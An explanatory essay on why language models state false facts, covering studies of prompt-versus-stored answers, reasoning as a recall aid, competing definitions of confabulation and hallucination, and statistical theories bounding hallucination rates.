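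Larger models more often gave their stored answer when the prompt contradicted it. The correlation between model size and the rate of stored answers was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors and company founders. Part of this correlation arises because some smaller models had no stored answer to give, rather than because they relied more on the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt didn't contradict the correct answer.

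Seventeen of the models gave the stored answer despite the false claim more often for countries whose names are common in general text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Their training data may have mentioned even the less common countries often enough, or word frequency in general text may be a poor guide to that data.

Unlike on WikiProfile, wording made a large difference. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of" changed how often the model gave the stored answer by 95 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 80 as the largest such change.) When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false claim with a fluent passage that elaborated on it, every model repeated the claim more often, by a median of 19 points. They also put a passage about plant cells between the claim and the question. With 128 tokens of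 this passage, Pythia 2.8B repeated the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%, whereas some Ministral and Qwen models repeated it far less. We therefore can't determine from a single prompt whether a model relies on its weights or its context.

Stored facts also affect how well a model uses a document that contains everything it needs to answer a question. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with others, and all nine models tested reasoned less accurately about the changed versions. On questions that required inference, accuracy fell by around 10%.

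### A hundred tries at one fact

When a model reasons before it answers, the text it writes also serves as cues for recall. Reasoning obviously helps with problems that have several steps, because the model can solve them one step at a time. Most factual questions can't be split into steps. For example, a model either retrieves the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame or it doesn't.

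In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless found large gains on such questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so each model had the same weights in both conditions. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built from fixed templates, such as who wrote a given book or which company makes a given product.

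They measured success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model answers a question $n$ times and $c$ answers are right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 right answers out of 100, pass@1 is 3% and pass@10 is about 27%.

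The advantage of reasoning persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened, which suggests that reasoning does more than make likely answers likelier. If that were its only effect, the advantage should shrink as $k$ grows, because repeated attempts without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. A large $k$ also rewards varied guessing, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason give right answers more consistently when reasoning is on, whereas varied guessing would make them less consistent.

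A few complicated questions don't explain the gains either. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not benefit more than the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### "Let me think."

One possible explanation is the extra computation that reasoning allows, regardless of its content. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones, so any extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers.

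Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. To check whether reasoning mode alone explained the gain, they also tried the sentence just once in the same mode. This did worse than the repeated version, so the length itself helped. In Pennington's case, the model gave the right year, 2018, with either real reasoning or the long filler. It answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong with a single "Let me think."

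More filler is not always better. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined steadily up to 16,000.

No amount of filler matched real reasoning over many attempts, but filler came close on a single attempt. With real reasoning, the model answered 27.9% of SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% of EntityQuestions correctly, on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Most of the improvement a user would notice in one answer may therefore come from extra computation.

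### Nine kings of Nepal

The content of the reasoning also affects recall. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons about a factual question, it often recalls related facts and rarely works through logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they named factual priming.

To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question and facts that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it answer again. As a control, they used meaningless text of similar length.

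The list of facts worked much better than the meaningless text. Even with reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the gain in pass@k that reasoning had produced. On EntityQuestions, a list in place of the reasoning did as well as the full reasoning, with far less computation. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text of the same length.

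That example is not quite a one-step question, since a model can count along the list. More generally, the lists could still give away the answer, because the filter kept facts that mentioned it in some other connection. The researchers therefore also tested stricter lists that left out every fact containing the answer. These helped less than the original lists but still clearly more than meaningless text.

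### False facts on the way to an answer

The facts a model generates as cues for its own recall can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact extracted from up to 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

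Hard questions could produce both false facts and false answers, so the researchers also compared reasoning with and without false facts for the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because some of the rates come from as few as ten answers, and random error in the rates for error-free reasoning would flatten the line even if false facts did no harm. The researchers also did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so the audit shows that false facts and false answers tend to occur together, but not how often one causes the other.

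Keeping only reasoning that contained at least one factual statement and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, this would require checking those statements, and a system that can search the web to check them could usually search for the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks during training.

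### Priming in people

The word "priming" comes from psychology. In the theory of spreading activation, which Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975, concepts form a network, and thinking of one spreads activation to its neighbours, making them easier to retrieve. Thinking of a doctor, for example, might make it easier to think of a nurse. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have a similar mechanism. Calderon and colleagues compare reasoning to the way people resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state, by thinking of related things or of where they learned the answer, but they don't claim that models have human-like cognitive processes.

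The experiments show a similar outcome, since recalling some facts helps the model recall another. But they measured only the answers, not whether anything spreads inside the network. They also compared related facts only with meaningless text, not with true facts about another subject, so it is uncertain whether the facts have to be related to the question.

In the human theory, activation temporarily changes how accessible a memory is. But a model's weights stay the same, and the facts it has written remain in its context, where attention can reach them for every later token. In this respect, the model is more like someone who makes notes and then reads them. A closer comparison would give people and models cues at various distances from the answer and test whether the benefit fades with distance in the same way.

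## What counts as confabulation

One of the wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai was 3 July. The model may have had no date for him and made up a plausible one, or it may have learned a wrong date from a web page. Only the made-up date would be a confabulation in the broad sense, which is a specific false answer that a model gives as fact but builds from general patterns instead of retrieving.

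Models also give false or doubtful answers in other ways:

- A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. A model that has no date for Kalai has nothing to conceal.
- A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text. Its recall works, but what it learned was wrong.
- It can misread a document in its prompt. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, give the example of a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumped over a creek, mistranslated so that a girl jumps over a river.
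- It can make a slip in reasoning. Berberette and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for two times the derivative of $3x^2$, which is $12x$, and it answered 12.
- It can admit to guessing, as in "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July". The date is no better, but the reader knows to check it.

These distinctions depend on how a model arrived at its answer, and a reader usually sees only the answer.

### False and absent

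Berberette and colleagues report that many authors define a hallucination as a false statement that does not appear in the training data. But a statement can meet only one of these conditions, because training data can include false statements and omit true ones.

| | In the training text | Not in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| True | The capital of France is Paris. | The artist Mohammed Racim was born before the footballer Wout Weghorst. |
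| False | People use only 10% of their brains. | An invented book or article title |

Probably no document compares Racim's age with Weghorst's, but a model can infer the answer from what it has learned about each. The claim about brains is a misconception that appears in many documents, so a model can learn it like any other statement. For the last case, Berberette and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for a source for its description of detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter. The model cited an article that doesn't exist and summarised it.

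Confabulations are usually false, like the invented title, but so are the results of many reasoning errors. A lucky guess is true, although the model produced it the same way as a confabulation. For example, a model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries.

Some researchers also use "hallucination" for statements that a supplied text doesn't support, whether or not they are true. By this definition, a translation that says the boy jumped over a large creek contains a hallucination even if the creek was large, because the Spanish sentence doesn't mention its size.

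### Answers that change with the random seed

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which of the likely tokens the program picks. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered correctly that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation and sometimes answered wrongly that it targets KRAS G12D.

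To detect such answers, they ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. Differences in wording don't count, so another language model first sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The probability of a meaning $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers $s$ that express it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

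$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. For those models, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. This substitute worked about as well in the experiments.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" twice. We then ask for someone's birthday ten times and get 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. If we treat every wording as a different answer, both questions have the same entropy:

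$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

Once we group the answers by meaning, the entropy for the capital falls to 0, while the entropy for the birthday stays at 1.03. The maximum for ten answers is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, reached when all ten have different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen right answer a more confident score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Semantic entropy did so 79% of the time, compared with 69% for both entropy based on wording and a classifier trained on the models' internal vectors. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all old now.

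The method measures disagreement between answers without checking whether they are true, so it can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B when BSkyB's digital television service launched, it answered 1998 once and 1 October 1998 twice. The sorting step treated the year and the full date as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The method also misses any mistake that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar warned in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024).

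Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent mistakes from their definition because they think that learned misconceptions, lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning have different causes and need different remedies. They attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, but their own example doesn't fit this explanation well. A model that sometimes names the right mutation has probably learned something about the drug, and models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

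### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation differently, even though Yarin Gal worked on both papers. They call any confident wrong answer a hallucination, where "confident" means only that the model doesn't express doubt. They then check whether the model can answer correctly when they change the wording of the question, the instructions or the settings for random sampling, without adding any hints. Each question gets one of four labels:

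1. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is no hallucination.
2. If it fails on the original but answers correctly in at least one other attempt, the error is a semantic illusion.
3. If every attempt fails and the model expresses uncertainty in at least one of them, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

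The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Llama 2 may have made a similar error on the Chinese question about the capital of Canada, when it answered "Toronto" after favouring "Ottawa" in its middle layers. Kim and colleagues would call this error a semantic illusion if the model answers another version of the question correctly.

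The rule doesn't quite match their definition of hallucination. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a reworded version correctly, the rule labels this a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even though the model never gave a confident wrong answer.

Trying more rewordings of a question can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to label it a semantic illusion. The share of errors labeled confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share where the model can't reach the fact. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 rewordings per question and found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels. Those labels agreed with the labels from all 30 at about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

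With enough attempts, a model can also find the right answer by luck. Thirty rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 attempts. If each were an independent random guess at a birthday, the chance of at least one being right would be 71%, compared with 3% for ten attempts. Real attempts often repeat each other, so the risk is smaller. In the typical semantic illusion, the model also answered more than one rewording correctly. The median share of rewordings answered correctly was 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random guesses at birthdays would be right far less often, but chance could produce these rates if a question has only a few likely answers.

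The labels also depend heavily on whether the instructions include an option to admit ignorance. Kim and colleagues labelled the errors once with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and again after adding a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
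| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Nearly all the confabulations disappeared, but a single "I don't know" among many confident wrong answers is enough to change the label, so the drop doesn't show that the models would usually have declined to answer.

### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Many of these methods look for signs of uncertainty. Seven of these detectors gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A method can therefore seem effective partly because it flags questions on which the model sometimes responds that it doesn't know.

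The detectors had the most trouble with the few confabulations that remained when the models were allowed to say "I don't know". They missed 50% of these and 36% of the semantic illusions, though individual methods differed widely. Methods that used a model's internal vectors detected confabulations better than methods that looked for signs of doubt in the text, because confabulations by definition contain none.

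The difference was larger for correction. On average, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations they detected. Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

Some of this difference follows from the labels, since an error that disappears when someone rewords the question is probably easier to correct by other means. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers the objection that the result is true by definition, but semantic illusions may still be the easier cases. Even so, the distinction is useful in practice, because it gives a reason to try another wording before adding a search engine.

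### Two wrong birthdays

The two definitions classify some simple cases differently. Suppose a model never expresses doubt about a birthday and always gets the original question wrong. It may give three different dates or the same date every time, and it may or may not answer correctly when the question is reworded.

| Wrong answers to the original question | Does a rewording produce the right date? | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
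|---|---|---|---|
| Three different dates | no | confabulation | confabulation |
| Three different dates | yes | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| The same date every time | no | not a confabulation | confabulation |
| The same date every time | yes | not a confabulation | semantic illusion |

The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai have a semantic entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the maximum for three answers, so Farquhar and colleagues would clearly count them as confabulation. Kim and colleagues couldn't label them yet, because all three answers came from the same wording of the question.

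A repeated wrong date has a semantic entropy of 0. Whether it is a confabulation in the broad sense depends on where it came from. The model may have learned it from a web page with a mistake, or it may give that date a high probability without ever having seen it next to the person's name. The models trained on invented biographies similarly came to give high probabilities to particular wrong values for unfamiliar names.

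If a program always picks the most likely token, even an arbitrary date will normally come out the same every time. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by sampling with a good deal of randomness. If a model's training text is public, we could also search it for the wrong date, although finding the date wouldn't prove that the model learned it there.

Both senses remain in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, uses "confabulation" for arbitrary or inconsistent answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do.

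### Hallucination, confabulation or fabrication

"Hallucination" is even less precise. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the paper of the same name, says the word now covers "almost every kind of being wrong". Kim and colleagues checked 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. About 40% used it for any factual error, 35% for confident errors, 21% for text unfaithful to a supplied source, and 4% for text that contradicted itself. They also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

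Critics also object to the comparison with people, because a person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there, whereas a language model answering a question doesn't perceive anything. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), an early blog post on the subject, recommends "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with plausible stories. Berberette and colleagues also prefer it, but they want further terms from psychology for particular errors. They call the invented article on detritivores a case of source amnesia, which in people means remembering something but not where one learned it. That seems a poor fit, since the model made up a source rather than just forgetting one.

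In a study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". The term avoids the medical comparison, but in everyday English it can suggest an intention to deceive.

### The case for "bullshit"

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's output should be called "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A student who writes confidently about a book they haven't read is bullshitting rather than lying, and may get some things right. The philosophers think ChatGPT always works like this, because it predicts likely text by the same process whether the result is true or false. They object that "hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest something unusual happens when the output is false. They also worry that "hallucination" misleads the public and encourages the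 wrong remedies, because it implies that the program misperceived its sources and needs better ones.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The paper states confidently that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions.

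Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that even the soft version applies so easily. A program without a mind may be unable to be indifferent to the truth, or to say anything at all. The wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a statement it hasn't first assessed for truth.

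Under this definition, a model can bullshit but doesn't have to. In autumn 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it replied to the same prompt that it knew of no such incident. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers. But OpenAI may simply have trained it to reply more cautiously, and two conversations aren't enough to tell which.

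The Times Higher Education opinion piece *ChatGPT is not bullshit* argues that the Glasgow philosophers misunderstood both the technology and Frankfurt, whose concerns were moral. Their use of "bullshit" is also unhelpful for studying errors, because it covers true answers too and so gives "Paris" and "3 July" the same label.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They describe three ways a metaphor can fail. The things compared may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms". There may be no known way to match their parts, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the comparison may rest on something unclear, as in "life is hell". Pantsar and Fabry speak of "factual mistakes" instead, and ask what we would lose by giving up the mental metaphors. One loss would be a short name for a particular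 kind of mistake, since "factual mistake" also covers learned misconceptions. A new technical term could fill that gap without borrowing from psychology.

### Facts and usage

If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong date, whether to call that a confabulation is purely a question of usage. Farquhar and colleagues could agree with Kim and colleagues about every answer the model gave and still label the error differently. The choice between "confabulation" and "fabrication" is also a question of usage. Whether a program without a mind can be indifferent to the truth is a philosophical question, and more data about its errors won't settle it.

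Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Everyone agrees that a model produces both true and false answers by predicting tokens, but the calculations inside the network may differ between recalling an answer and making one up. Researchers can test this. They could also use a survey to find out whether the word "hallucination" gives people false ideas about chatbots.

It is also a factual question whether errors that vary have different causes from errors that stay the same. Kim and colleagues showed that semantic illusions are easier to correct than confabulations, but that doesn't establish that the two have different causes.

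Differences in usage can still make results misleading. Suppose further training makes a model give the same wrong birthday every time instead of three different ones. The model has stopped confabulating by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but nothing has changed by Kim and colleagues' definition, as long as no rewording of the question produces the right date.

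## Why a model trained on true text still produces false facts

Some of a model's errors repeat false statements in its training text, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Two lines of theory exclude this cause by assuming that every statement in the text is true. In the first, models still produce falsehoods because no text covers every fact. In the second, the text covers every fact, but the model has too little storage to keep true and false claims apart.

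### The next birthday in the text

The first argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read the post can't work out whether this is true. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn from other examples how to tell that 572 is less than 120,523.

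Birthdays are arbitrary too. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of 5 million better-known people. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same sources to be about someone whose birthday isn't already in the text?

Alan Turing found that the chance of the next observation being new can be estimated by the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once. This is now called the Good-Turing estimate. It works because a statement removed at random from the 100 million can stand in for the next one. The removed statement is new to the remaining text if it was the only one about that person, which is true of 20% of the statements. So about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the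 text doesn't contain.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. In our example, 80% of the people (20 million of 25 million) appear once, but the singleton rate is 20% because it is a share of statements, not of people.

The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. If we group all statements to which the model gives about the same probability, their average frequency in real text should match it. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because the penalty $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A model that could only repeat the birthdays it had seen would get an infinite penalty for the next new one. A model that predicts well therefore keeps about 20% of its probability for statements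 it hasn't seen.

The model has no way to distinguish the true statements from the false ones among these. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% probability goes to false statements, and about a fifth of the birthday statements the model generates will be wrong.

The number of birthdays that appeared once only indicates how many others the text leaves out, so the errors need not involve the ones that appeared. A model that remembered all 25 million people's birthdays perfectly would still make these errors, all about other people.

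### Is this statement valid?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reached a similar result by a more general route, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an updated version. They relate generating text to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text. The other half are random errors. Any language model can take the test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

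$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that it gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. When there are prompts, it is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
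- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the model's total probability for all statements above the threshold and the share of real text that consists of those statements.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of mistake a model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice the error's $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ share of the test. If it rejects valid statements, it has given them low probabilities. A model with $\delta = 0$ puts as much total probability below the $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ threshold as real text does. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of two appears here because valid statements have half their normal weight in the test.

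We can check this bound with the birthday example. Suppose the questions mention people as often as the text does, so 20% are about people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365 for these unseen birthdays and gives the right date for everyone else. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, it rejects every date for the unseen birthdays, including the right ones. Valid statements make up half of the test, and a fifth of them are about unseen birthdays, so the model gets 10% of the test wrong. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% minus 0.5 percentage points, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

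For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that uses the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. If a model learns from $N$ examples, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{w} - s_N - \delta,$$

where $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term $s_N = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ allows for chance in which facts the text includes. With 100 million examples it is 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model in our example must have an error rate of at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples the term is 0.9, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does almost as well as the bound allows. In our example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

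Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

### What the theorem rules out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026), which analyses the same framework, describes this as a lack of any reliable signal that separates facts from hallucinations outside the training text. Many real facts do offer a signal, such as the name Alighieri, which suggests that a poet probably came from Italy. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it can learn their habits. Their theorem allows for some patterns, but its guarantee weakens as individual unseen facts become easier to guess, so it suits birthdays much better than nationalities.

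Post-training may make a model less calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities that the base version of GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, so the result is only indirect evidence that the theorem's bound does not apply to chatbots.

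A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in that text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful program, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

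The theorem rules out a model that learns arbitrary facts from a limited sample of text, remains calibrated to it and has an error rate far below the singleton rate. It allows a model that recalls everything it has read and declines all other questions, but adding "I don't know" to the training text won't necessarily produce one. If the text gives a date for half of the questions about obscure people, a calibrated model will tend to give a date about half the time, whether or not it has seen the correct date. Post-training could change this, though Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing make this harder.

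The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would assign a high probability to one wrong date. A calibrated model with no information spreads its guesses over the whole calendar, and DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai look like such guesses. But the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies assigned higher probabilities to particular wrong values than a calibrated model would.

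### More singletons, more errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by varying the singleton rate. They began with very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This result is compatible with the theorem even though a perfectly calibrated model would show a steeper rise, because these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate increased.

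Miao and Kearns then deliberately made a model less calibrated. They trained T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of 28%, and in the last stage of training they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same.

This agrees with the theory, but the hallucination test let the model choose whom to write about. A model that has learned some people especially well will probably write about them more often, and Miao and Kearns explain the improvement in much the same way. The model may have written more about people it knew well without getting better at avoiding guesses about people it doesn't know. The method also worked less well in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repetition at the end of training made them hallucinate more,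 and repetition at the start reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10%.

The singleton rate also can't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented book or article. Authors want people to find their work, so most real titles appear in several places, such as personal web pages, CVs and other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Kalai and colleagues similarly note in their 2026 paper that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. To explain such errors, we need a theory of what a model can retain from its training text.

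### A filter with false alarms

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) offer a theory that treats recall as a membership test, in which the model decides whether a claim belongs to the set of facts. They assume a closed world, in which the model has seen every fact and all other claims are false. With unlimited storage, the model could accept every fact and reject everything else. Programmers often use a Bloom filter for membership tests.

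A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the program uses a fixed formula to convert it into a few positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it calculates the item's positions the same way and accepts the item if all those bits are 1. Suppose Einstein's birthday sets bits 2, 5 and 9, and Darwin's sets bits 3, 7 and 9. If a false claim about someone else's birthday converts to positions 2, 3 and 7, the filter accepts it even though nobody stored it.

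Such a filter never rejects an item it has stored, but it accepts some it hasn't. In return, it needs very little memory. A filter that wrongly accepts 1% of other items needs at least $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits per stored item, however long the items are.

A language model can express degrees of confidence, so Guo and Li ask how a system with limited memory should score claims between 0 and 1. They use a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining. A fact with score $x$ has a penalty of $-\ln x$, and a false claim has a penalty of $-\ln(1-x)$. The facts follow no pattern, and false claims vastly outnumber them. As the number of false claims per fact grows without limit, the minimum memory per fact approaches

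$$\sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)} \ \text{ bits},$$

where $\mu_K(x)$ is the share of facts with score $x$ and $\mu_N(x)$ is the share of false claims with that score. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A system that scored facts and false claims alike would need no memory.

The best solution gives every fact the same high confidence score. It gives most false claims a score of 0, but it gives a fraction $q$ of them the same score as the facts. The formula then gives $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact, as for a filter. With 6.6 bits per fact, 1% of false claims score as high as the facts, and with 2 bits, 25% do. No cutoff on the score can separate these claims from the facts.

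A false claim can reduce the memory requirement only if it shares a score with facts, because the formula only includes scores that some facts have. If the model marks a false claim as doubtful by giving it a middling score that no fact has, this saves no memory and adds a penalty, so a score of 0 would be better.

A system that only accepts or rejects claims can accept fewer false ones if it also rejects some facts. The table uses Guo and Li's formula for this case, with 6.6 bits per fact.

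| Facts wrongly rejected | False claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

Whether hallucination is the best strategy therefore depends on how we weigh rejecting a fact against accepting a false claim. The logarithmic penalty for confidently rejecting a fact is severe, so it favours recalling every fact and accepting some false claims. Someone who would rather hear "I don't know" might prefer the last row. But as the number of possible false claims grows without limit, a system can avoid accepting any of them only by rejecting everything or having unlimited memory.

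### Random strings and book numbers

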